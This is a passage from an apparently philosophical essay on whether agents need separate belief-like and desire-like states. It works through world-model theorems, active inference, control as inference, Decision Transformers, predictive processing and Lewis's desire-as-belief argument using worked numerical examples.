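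The proof gives the agent a choice between two ways to achieve a goal. Suppose we want to know how often the delivery robot gets through a crowded corridor. We ask it either to flash its light and then get through on at most *k* of its next 100 attempts, or to sound its horn and then get through on more than *k*. A competent robot will sound its horn when *k* is small and flash its light when *k* is large. If it switches at about *k* = 50, the probability of getting through is about 0.5. We can repeat this for every place and action until we have the whole transition table, without looking inside the robot.

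The accuracy of the result depends on two numbers. The depth *n* is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The corridor test has a depth of 201, counting two steps for each attempt (reaching the corridor, then getting through or not) and one for the robot's initial signal. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 180), or about 0.05. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the corridor floods once in a thousand trips, the bound is about 0.003, three times the probability of a flood, so the robot could be competent without having learned about the floods.

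The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues prove that no model of the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because such an agent could choose perfectly without encoding any of them.

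They also tested a version of their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. They still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals.

Later work relaxes several of these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good average performance. He also shows that an agent with incomplete observations needs a belief-like memory. A capable agent has to store two histories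 differently if its tasks require clearly different predictions after each. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never require.

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), considers an agent that must adapt to changes in its environment while its utility function stays fixed. In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The paper proves that, in almost all such problems, an agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes must have learned the true causal model, and that a nearly optimal agent must have learned an approximate one.

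They assume that the agent knows what has changed, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect utility. The last assumption excludes the delivery robot, because its movements change its location, but they expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases. The causal model also covers only the things that directly or indirectly affect the agent's utility. If the colour of the ward's walls doesn't affect anything the doctor cares about, the doctor can ignore it. The goal still determines how much of the world the agent has to represent, but not what an accurate representation of that part would be.

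These theorems fit with the work on value equivalence. An agent with a single goal needs very little information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy contains *n* log *m* bits of such information, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too little to specify 1,900 transition probabilities with any precision. Each further goal rules out more false models, and an agent that can achieve enough goals must contain enough information to reconstruct the true model.

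But containing the information is different from having a belief-like state. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, but it would have no entry for whether a particular corridor was open. An engineer who learned that the corridor had closed would have to change every action that depended on it. The theorem also assumes that the agent receives its goal as a separate input, so it can't show that a capable agent must keep its own goals apart from its beliefs.

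Finally, the method recovers the true transition probabilities because it assumes that the agent is actually competent. To find out what an agent *believes*, we would have to assume instead that it acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. Richens and colleagues show that the same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. We would still need to know the agent's goal, as we should expect given the problem of inferring beliefs from choices.

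### Wishful errors without wishes

An agent may also overestimate how well its actions will turn out, even if each of its estimates is correct on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The agent chooses the action with the higher estimate. Both estimates are −1 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the higher one is +1. The estimated value of the chosen action therefore averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, although the action is worth 0. With ten such actions, the average rises to 0.998.

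The direction of the error depends on what the agent wants. An agent that had the same estimates but wanted the lowest number would choose the action with the lower estimate, which would average −0.5. Both agents would be disappointed by half a point, in opposite directions. They would look like wishful thinkers, although neither had adjusted any estimate to suit its wishes. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

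The effect can spread through a Q-learner's stored values, because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. If that estimate is too high by 0.5 on average, a discount factor of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the value of the action that led there, and further updates carry the error back to earlier actions.

A planner has the same problem with errors in its world model. Suppose the delivery robot's model is accurate almost everywhere but wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a closed glass door. A randomly chosen route would seldom include the door. But a planner that compares thousands of routes will pick a route through the door, because the error makes it look like a short cut. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan the agent selects.

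One remedy is to use separate estimates for choosing an action and for valuing it, as Hado van Hasselt did in 2010 with double Q-learning. In the example with two actions, a second estimate with independent errors would be 0 on average for whichever action the agent chose. For planners, researchers often train several models and lower the score of any plan on which the models disagree. If some of them predict that the glass door will stop the robot, the short cut gets a lower score. The robot can also plan a few steps at a time, checking its position before it plans again. If it still runs into the door, the engineer can add the collision to the models' training data.

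A plan's score that includes a penalty for uncertainty is ambiguous in the same way as a stored action value. If a robot avoids a corridor, the score doesn't show whether that is because its models disagree or because it gets less reward there. If the engineer stores the penalty separately from the reward, the penalty can shrink as the robot learns about the corridor, while the reward stays the same.

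## Agents that encode goals as predictions

The designs described so far use probabilities for facts and another kind of number, such as a reward or a utility, for goals. Some researchers represent both as probabilities. A heating controller built this way has the goal of a warm room in the sense that one of its probability distributions gives warm readings a high probability, and it acts to make its readings fit that distribution. If a goal is just another prediction, an agent might not need desire-like states.

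### Preferences as a probability distribution

Active inference is the best-known theory of this kind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from his free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by minimizing free energy, roughly the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. An active inference agent has a generative model, which gives the probabilities of changes in the world and of observations in each state. It also has a probability distribution *C* over observations, which describes its preferences.

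The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, *G*, and prefers the plan with the lowest score. (Researchers in this field call a fixed sequence of actions a policy, but "plan" avoids confusion with the usual sense of that word.) *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) splits the score into risk and ambiguity. With preferences over observations, it is

*G* = Σ *Q*(*o*) ln( *Q*(*o*) ÷ *C*(*o*) ) + Σ *Q*(*s*) *H*(*o* | *s*)

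where *Q* gives the agent's predictions if it follows the plan. The first sum is the risk. It measures how far the predicted observations *o* are from the preferred ones, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The second sum is the ambiguity, the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe in each state *s*. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one observation is possible.

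Suppose the heating controller's thermometer shows only "warm" or "cold" and is always right, so the ambiguity is zero. *C* gives "warm" 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. The controller can run the boiler on low, leave it off or run it at full power, which give a warm room with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 1. The risk of running it on low is

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.044

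| Plan | Chance of "warm" | *G* (lower is better) | Expected utility if utility is ln *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.044 | −0.545 |
| Off | 0.3 | 1.03 | −1.64 |
| Full | 1 | 0.105 | −0.105 |

The controller runs the boiler on low, although full power would make the room warm for certain. This is because *C* sets a target probability for "warm", which a plan can exceed. A plan with a 0.9 chance of "warm" would match the target exactly and score zero, the best possible score.

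No agent that maximizes expected utility would rank these plans this way, whatever value it put on warm and cold rooms. Expected utility changes linearly with the chance of a warm room, so a chance of 0.8 can't be better than both 0.3 and 1. The last column shows an expected-utility maximizer that uses the logarithm of *C* as its utility and runs the boiler at full power.

The two scores for the low setting differ by 0.500, the entropy of an 80:20 chance. Because the thermometer is accurate, the controller also expects to learn this much by reading it. At full power the controller would learn nothing, since it already knows the result. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes information gain as an intrinsic objective in active inference. Unlike the agent in the tiger problem, the controller counts information in a plan's favour even when it will never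 use that information.

Ambiguity removes this credit when an observation is uninformative. If the low setting heated only a back room, where a broken thermometer shows "warm" 80% of the time whatever the temperature, the setting's risk would still be 0.044, but its ambiguity would be 0.500. The total of 0.545 would be worse than the score for full power.

The strength of the preference therefore matters in a way that it doesn't in Savage's theory, where doubling every utility leaves every choice the same. Doubling the logarithms of the controller's preferences moves the preferred chance of "warm" from 0.9 to about 0.988, and the controller then runs the boiler at full power. (It switches once the preferred chance passes about 0.92.)

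Indifference also needs special treatment. If *C* gave "warm" and "cold" 0.5 each, the controller would favour plans that made the temperature as unpredictable as a coin toss. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) avoids this by setting the preferred probabilities equal to the predicted ones when the agent has no preference, which makes the risk zero.

### When active inference maximizes reward

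An engineer can make an active inference agent pursue reward by making its preferences extreme. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that an agent picks action sequences that maximize reward if its preferences rule out every course of events except those with the highest reward. In the heating example, that means giving "warm" a preferred probability of 1. Any plan that might leave the room cold then has infinite risk.

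They also found that standard active inference can guarantee the best action only when the agent plans one step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that such a score doesn't represent how later actions would depend on what the agent observes in the meantime.

Suppose the delivery robot can take the faulty lift, which is equally likely to go to the first or third floor. Someone on each floor will accept the parcel, but the robot must turn left on the first floor and right on the third. A delivery by lift is worth 10, and a delivery by stairs is worth 8. "Take the lift, then turn left" and "take the lift, then turn right" each succeed half the time, so each has an expected value of 5, and a robot that compares fixed sequences of actions takes the stairs. A robot that plans to look at the floor number before turning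 can expect 10 from the lift. Planning again after each step wouldn't help the first robot, because it never enters the lift.

Sophisticated inference, a recursive version of active inference, makes later actions depend on later observations. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it can maximize reward over any finite number of steps. They assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.

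In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) find that when preferences are less extreme, the two objectives are separated by the entropy of the states the agent visits. They let the agent's actions depend on the state and hold its world model fixed. The preference and ambiguity terms then behave like ordinary rewards, since visiting a state twice as often doubles its contribution, but no fixed reward for each state can reproduce the entropy term.

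They show that an agent can still improve its policy using local rewards, but it has to recalculate them as the policy changes. Apart from a constant, the local reward for a reading in the heating example is ln(*C* ÷ *Q*). If the controller's policy makes the room warm 80% of the time, "warm" earns ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) = 0.12 and "cold" earns ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = −0.69, so the controller should make the room warm more often. If the policy makes the room warm 95% of the time, "warm" earns −0.05 and "cold" earns 0.69. The controller now gains by letting the room get cold more often, though *C* hasn't changed. An ordinary reward for warmth wouldn't depend on the controller's policy.

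Active inference and reinforcement learning are often closer in practice than in theory. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) argues that choosing *C*, the agent's prior preferences, effectively amounts to designing a reward function. Large active inference systems commonly include the reward from a reinforcement-learning task among the agent's observations and mark high rewards as preferred. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference often performs comparably to classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. But such results don't show that an agent can do without a separately specified goal if its designers supplied the reward as an observation.

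### Treating success as already observed

Control as inference, another approach, starts from an ordinary reward and converts it into a probability. Emanuel Todorov and others developed the idea in the late 2000s, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a standard presentation. A yes-or-no variable *O* is added to each step, and it stands for success. Its probability depends on the reward *r*:

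*P*(*O* = yes | *s*, *a*) = *e*^*r*(*s*, *a*)

Rewards have to be zero or negative, since otherwise some probabilities would be greater than 1. (An engineer can ensure this by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them.) The agent then reasons as if it had observed success at every step, and infers which actions it must have taken. For a whole course of events τ,

*P*(τ | success) ∝ *P*(τ) × *e*^(total reward of τ)

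Suppose the delivery robot can turn left for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of −2, and has no initial tendency towards either. Given that it succeeded, the probability that it turned left is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−2) ≈ 0.88, so the robot turns left 88% of the time. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number would make it almost always turn left. When the result of each action is certain, this is a reasonable way to choose, and it lets engineers use existing methods of probabilistic inference for planning.

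It goes wrong when the result depends on chance. Suppose the robot goes to a flat where the customer is equally likely to be in, for a reward of 0, or out, for a reward of −2. The same calculation gives

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × *e*^−2) = 0.88

as the probability that she is in. The robot has learned nothing about her. It has only assumed that the trip succeeds, and the assumption has changed its estimate of a fact along with its choice of action.

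This makes the robot take bad risks. The trip has an expected reward of −1, but its calculated value is ln(0.5 + 0.5 × *e*^−2) = −0.57. If leaving the parcel at a depot has a guaranteed reward of −0.8, the robot will choose the trip 56% of the time, although the depot has the higher expected reward. Levine explains that such an agent in effect assumes it has some control over the environment's dynamics as well as its own actions.

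Levine's solution is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent looks for the policy that brings the predicted course of events as close as possible to the "successful" one, while every chance event keeps its original probability. This is equivalent to maximizing

expected total reward + expected entropy of the agent's choices

The customer is again in with probability 0.5, the trip is worth −1, and the robot chooses the trip only 45% of the time. The robot still makes the trip fairly often because the entropy term rewards variety in its actions.

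The solution restores the separation that the method seemed to remove. Conditioning on success can now change the probabilities of actions but not those of facts, so the engineer has to specify which variables are actions and which are facts before the inference starts. Levine concedes that this is less convenient than plain probabilistic inference, though it is a standard form of approximate inference. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that Levine's framing also falls short as an account of reinforcement learning, in which the agent also has to learn how an unknown system works.

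### Asking a sequence model for a high score

A sequence model can make the same mistake with no explicit world model. In 2021, Lili Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the total reward, or return, that followed. An engineer then enters a high return, and the model takes the action it predicts would come next in a record with that return.

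The requested return looks desire-like, since the engineer can change it without retraining the model. But it also carries information about what happened in the records, including the effects of luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, but it never earns exactly 1.

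If the engineer asks for a return of 1, the model considers only records with that return. Two thirds of these contain the safe action and one third contain the gamble, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the gamble did precede a third of the returns of 1, and the records in which it lost don't match the requested return.

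Paster and colleagues prove when a model of this kind can reliably reach a target, given unlimited data. It can do so only if selecting the records that hit the target doesn't change the apparent probabilities of what happens after each action. This is Levine's condition of fixed dynamics, applied to the choice of target. Their method, ESPER, tries to meet it in three steps:

1. It sorts the records into groups that reflect how the agent behaved, while a second network checks that the grouping doesn't help to predict chance events.
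2. It calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains the sequence model to predict actions from this average instead of the return of a single record.

In the gambling example, each group could contain the records of a single action. Every record of the gamble would then have the label −2.5, even those where it won, and a request for 1 would match only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns action values from recorded data. The highest possible average score on each task was 1.

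| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over only three runs, on tasks that Paster and colleagues designed to involve chance. The Decision Transformer also beat CQL at Connect Four, so confusing luck with skill doesn't always ruin performance. The problem didn't show up in most earlier benchmarks because they involved little or no chance, so a sequence of actions that worked once would usually work again.

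### Desires as stubborn predictions

Engineers can fix these programs without deciding whether people have desires, but Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark make a broader claim about minds. Their research programme, predictive processing, describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors. The brain can reduce an error by revising the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. On this view, a thirsty person drinks because she predicts that she will not be thirsty.

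Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled optimism*, defend treating goals as predictions. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, quote them as finding "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Friston has called the result a desert landscape, because the theory replaces goals, drives and rewards with predictions. The theory appeals largely because one principle would cover both perception and action, and perhaps simpler living things too.

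A common objection to the claim that the brain's only goal is to reduce prediction error is the dark-room problem. If the claim were true, a person should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise her. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the idea to a 1992 remark by the mathematician David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction to nirvana and didn't mean it as an objection. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related concerns rather than a single argument.

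Defenders reply that a person in a dark room predicts a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37 degrees as well as darkness, and she can't stop predicting these however long she goes without food. As she gets hungry, the prediction error grows, and she can remove it only by leaving the room to eat. This explains why she leaves, but it relies on a prediction that doesn't change with the evidence, which is what we would expect of a desire.

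A prediction's precision, meaning its weight relative to incoming evidence, determines how strongly it resists revision. Yon and colleagues object that this weighting is zero-sum. Suppose a device has a single state, which predicts 20 degrees, and its sensor reads 17. If the prediction gets 90% of the weight, the device estimates the temperature at 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 17 = 19.7 degrees, which keeps the target but is wrong about the room. If the sensor gets 90%, the estimate is 17.3 degrees and the target is nearly lost. A thermostat avoids this problem because it stores the reading and the target separately.

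Yon and colleagues give the example of a person reaching for a mug. One state can't represent both that her hand is by her side and that she wants it on the mug. According to the theory, she ignores evidence of her hand's position until the movement is complete, but people notice when something disturbs a reach and correct it on the way. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speech, since speakers also monitor and correct their movements as they speak. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they don't think this can be true of every level.

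They also mention people with addictions, who may crave a drug that they expect not to enjoy. This seems weaker evidence, because a defender could describe this case as two predictions about different things, that the person will take the drug and that it will be unpleasant.

Klein's main objection is that the proposed solutions to the dark-room problem either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, summarize an argument he made in 2020. The prediction "when I'm thirsty, I drink water" has to resist evidence, or a long period without water would teach a person that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But she also has to revise it when she learns that the water is contaminated. Adding an exception for contamination wouldn't be enough, because the theory would need endless other exceptions. If her desires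 were separate from her predictions, she could just stop wanting the water.

Defenders have further developed the idea that some predictions have priority. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) call these predictions "first priors" and use them to explain how a person's feelings guide her towards what matters to her. But if first priors keep their priority regardless of the evidence, they are desire-like by the functional definition, even if defenders class them as predictions.

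### Which numbers the evidence changes

In 2022, Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer replied to the critics from inside active inference. They argued that its formal models of decision-making do contain separate belief-like and desire-like terms, so the models don't contradict everyday psychology. Junker and colleagues make a similar case. They distinguish older models, which rely on stubborn predictions, from models that use expected free energy. The newer models usually store their probabilities in three tables:

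- **A** gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- **B** gives the probability of each change of state under each plan.
- **C** gives the preferred observations.

The heating controller can be used to test Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer's reply. Suppose a window jams open and, after some cold evenings, the controller lowers the probability in table B that the low setting will warm the room from 0.8 to 0.3. The low setting's score worsens from 0.044 to 1.03, so the controller switches to full power if that still warms the room reliably. Its preference for "warm", stored in C, stays at 0.9. A and B therefore follow the evidence, while C stays the same and directs the choice, as the reply requires.

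The example also shows why *C* can't be a prediction in the ordinary sense. For the low setting, the controller now gives "warm" a probability of 0.3 in *Q* and 0.9 in *C*. If both were beliefs about what the thermometer will show, they would contradict each other. They are consistent because *Q* describes what the plan will lead to and *C* describes what the controller is trying to bring about. Friston and his colleagues call preferences prior beliefs, but Junker and colleagues point out that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, whatever its direction of fit.

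However, storing preferences in a separate table doesn't stop observations from changing them. In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues let agents learn C by counting observations, so an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most. Suppose the controller's 0.9 stands for nine "warm" readings and one "cold", and the boiler then fails for 20 days, adding 20 cold readings. C now gives "warm" only 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. When an engineer repairs the boiler and the three plans regain their original chances of a "warm" reading, the controller leaves the boiler off because it has learned to prefer a cold house. Leaving it off gets the best possible score of 0, compared with 0.53 for the low setting and 1.20 for full power.

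In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal similarly learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to Italy who chooses from a menu at random, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, and concludes that it is her favourite food. People sometimes grow fond of what is familiar, but they can also dislike a dish after one bite.

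Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing can explain how someone expects one thing and wants another only if C changes in a different way from A and B, in which case the theory contains desires. If the same evidence updates all three in the same way, the theory keeps its single principle but can't explain the difference between expecting and wanting. The reply by Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer therefore succeeds for agents with a fixed C by giving up the claim that there are only predictions.

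*Active Inference* (2026) treats this separation as an advantage for explaining an artificial agent's behaviour, because each variable has a defined role and an observer can read beliefs and preferences directly. This is true of the heating controller, because an engineer can print out its three tables. It is less certain for large systems in which neural networks replace the tables, since calling part of a network the preference model doesn't guarantee that only preferences affect it. An engineer could check by giving the system new evidence about the boiler and seeing whether its preferred temperature changes.

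## Whether a belief about what is good can be a desire

Active inference treats goals as predictions about what an agent will observe, while an older proposal treats them as beliefs about what is good. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to look after her sick uncle, and goes to see him. Her judgement may be an ordinary belief that moves her only because she also wants to do what she ought to do. Or it may be enough to move her by itself, in which case a single state both represents what she takes to be a fact and motivates her to act on it.

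### The Humean theory and besires

The explanation that adds a separate desire comes from the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. Modern Humeans say that beliefs and desires are distinct existences and that no belief motivates anyone by itself. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, adds that for Humeans, reasoning can't produce a new desire unless an earlier desire contributes.

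David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) considers an apparent counterexample to the Humean theory that belief cannot move us to act without desire. A department has to hire either Neiss, your affable old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, so you seem to have acted on a belief against your desires. Lewis defends the theory by distinguishing warm desires, like the desire to have Neiss as a colleague, from cold ones, like the desire to hire the best candidate, which can move you without any enthusiasm.

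If we answer this way and count whatever moved the voter as a desire, no vote could ever be evidence against the theory. It is more useful to ask whether the voter has a state she could lose while keeping her belief about Meane.

Some anti-Humeans think she may not. They hold that certain states, called besires, are both beliefs and desires. *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* defines a besire that *p* as a single mental state made up of a belief that *p* and a desire to act as if that belief is true. On this view, judging it right to visit the uncle already includes some motivation to visit him. A besire resembles the hen's food call, except that a person can also reason with it, for example by inferring that her brother ought to visit too.

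### People who judge and are not moved

The standard objection is that people can make such judgements without being motivated to act on them. Alfred Mele imagines a woman, Eve, who becomes severely depressed after losing her husband and children. She still thinks she has a duty to care for her sick uncle but has no motivation to do it. Michael Smith argued that if someone can have the belief without the motivation, the two are separate states.

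Swartzer replies that the objection tacitly assumes that a state can't be an ultimate source of motivation if someone could be in it without being moved by it. The same assumption would probably rule out desires too, since Eve may still want her uncle to be looked after and yet not get out of bed. A Humean could say that desires move people only when nothing interferes, but a defender of besires can say the same about moral judgements.

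I think this reply is right, and the functional definitions support it. A thermostat's setting is still desire-like after somebody cuts the wires to the furnace, so Eve's inaction doesn't show that her judgement lacks the function of moving her. Her recovery might be more informative. If her interest in food, friends and duty all returned together, that would suggest her judgement had kept this function but something had blocked it, as the cut wires block the thermostat. If she had lost only her interest in duty, and it returned while her opinions stayed the same, a separate desire would be the better explanation.

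The amoralist is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes this figure as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them, so we can't blame the indifference on illness. A defender of besires can deny that the amoralist really makes the judgements, which looks like special pleading, or can claim only that moral judgements are *sometimes* enough by themselves to motivate people. The amoralist is not a counterexample to this weaker claim, which would still refute the Humean theory if true.

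### Lewis's argument

Lewis attacked a precise version of the anti-Humean view, which he called desire as belief. It holds that a rational agent desires something exactly to the extent that she believes it to be good. For simplicity, he treated goodness as all or nothing and measured desires from 0 to 1:

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A* is good)

Lewis worked within Jeffrey's theory, where *V*(*A*) is how much the agent would welcome the news that *A* is true. His 1988 proof is complicated, but he gave a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996). The simpler proof also assumes invariance, meaning that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how desirable *A* is.

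When the agent learns *A*, her degree of belief that *A* is good becomes *P*(*A* is good | *A*), so by Lewis's equation this is also her new desire for *A*. By invariance, it must equal her old desire. Therefore

*P*(*A* is good) = *P*(*A* is good | *A*)

Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job. Suppose a voter gives *A* and "it would be good if Meane got the job" a probability of 0.5 each, and treats the two as independent. Both sides of the equation are then 0.5. A reliable colleague now tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true.

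| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that hiring Meane would be good has risen to 2/3. But he gets the job in only two of the remaining cases, and hiring him is good in one of those two, so the probability that it is good given that he gets the job is still 1/2. By Lewis's equation, the voter now desires the appointment to degree 2/3, and this would fall to 1/2 if she heard that he had got the job, which Invariance does not allow.

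The voter only revised her probabilities in the standard way. Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief thesis must be false, because giving up the standard way of learning from evidence would be worse. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that weakening the equation to near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because a change in probabilities can make the two sides differ widely.

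Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, objects to the table itself. He argues that if desire as belief is true, the probability that *A* is good has to be the probability of a good outcome *given A*. That would be 1/2 both before and after the colleague's remark, so it is a mistake to treat the appointment and its goodness as independent propositions, as in the table. Lewis could answer with his earlier proof that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument, and that the proof is disputed.

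### Giving up invariance

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, agree with Lewis that three claims can't all be true: that desire equals belief in goodness, that learning *A* never changes the desire for *A*, and that *A* is sometimes correlated with its own goodness. They show that the first two are consistent if there are no such correlations. In their construction, a possible world consists of all the plain facts and all the truths about value, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those two parts. Learning a plain fact then leaves beliefs about value unchanged. The colleague's remark mixes fact and value, so it is not a plain fact.

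The drawback is that an agent built like this could never learn what is good from a plain fact. Bradley and List don't claim that facts and values can always be separated. They think invariance is what becomes implausible when the two are correlated.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Lewis could not use invariance, because it contradicts Jeffrey's theory. In that theory, news you already expect is worth little. Suppose that surviving the day is worth 100 more to someone than dying, and that news of what she already knows for certain is worth 0. If she has an even chance of surviving, the news that she will survive is worth 50 and the news that she won't is worth −50. If her chance is 0.99, the values are 1 and −99. As she becomes certain of surviving, the value of the good news falls to 0.

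In Lewis's equation, desire is how much the news would add, so someone who is sure of surviving has no desire to survive. That may seem odd, but only the amount the news would add has changed. She ranks the outcomes as she always did, and the gap between the two pieces of news stays at 100.

Lewis defended invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include a full account of what is good. If pain were the only good thing and we were all about to be in agony, our agony would be good whatever we actually think of pain, so the value of such a possibility can't depend on our beliefs. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that Lewis needs possibilities that include claims about their own goodness, and that an anti-Humean can do without these.

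### Changing what "good" means

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but find a loophole in its assumption that "*A* is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. If "good" works more like "here", what it expresses can vary with the state of mind of the person using it. On a simple subjectivist theory, for example, "it would be good if Meane got the job" means that the speaker approves of his getting it. When the colleague's remark changes the voter's attitudes, the sentence may then express a different proposition, while the figure of 2/3 applies to the original one.

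Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because if we may choose a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right probability. Subjectivism also makes it hard to see how two people could disagree about Meane, since each would only be reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people could still have something to discuss if they assume that their minds are alike, because a difference in attitudes would then indicate that somebody has made a mistake.

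A belief about what I approve of seems to me to report a desire rather than replace one. Hájek and Pettit's other proposal avoids this problem by keeping goodness fixed and letting only *rightness* vary. The right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness according to the agent's own probabilities, so new evidence can change which act is right without changing what counts as good.

Goodness also has to come in degrees. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two friends have fallen overboard and will drown without help. You are almost certain that saving one of them would be good, and you think saving both would be about twice as desirable. If desire equalled the probability of goodness, the probability that saving both is good would have to be nearly 2. With probabilities of 0.9 for one friend and 0.95 for both, saving the second would add only about 5% to the value of saving the first.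 The example also counts against a version of the equation based on causal decision theory, which Byrne and Hájek (1997) proposed in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* to avoid Lewis's proof.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. If *Gᵢ* is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

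*V*(*A*) = Σ *i* × *P*(*Gᵢ* | *A*)

If the degree of goodness is the number of friends who survive, saving one friend is worth 1 and saving both is worth 2. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this equation follows from Jeffrey's theory, as long as the worlds that count as good to a given degree can change when the agent learns something. They see this as support for Hájek and Pettit's loophole.

Broome thought that Humeans and anti-Humeans could both accept his equation and still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good. The equation also leaves open how many states an agent has. A rational person's desires might follow her beliefs about goodness because they are the same states, or because she has a standing desire for whatever is good.

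### A robot that is unsure what a person wants

Engineers have designed machines that calculate expected goodness in this way. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine play together and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the machine has only a probability for each hypothesis about it, and it revises these probabilities by watching what the person does.

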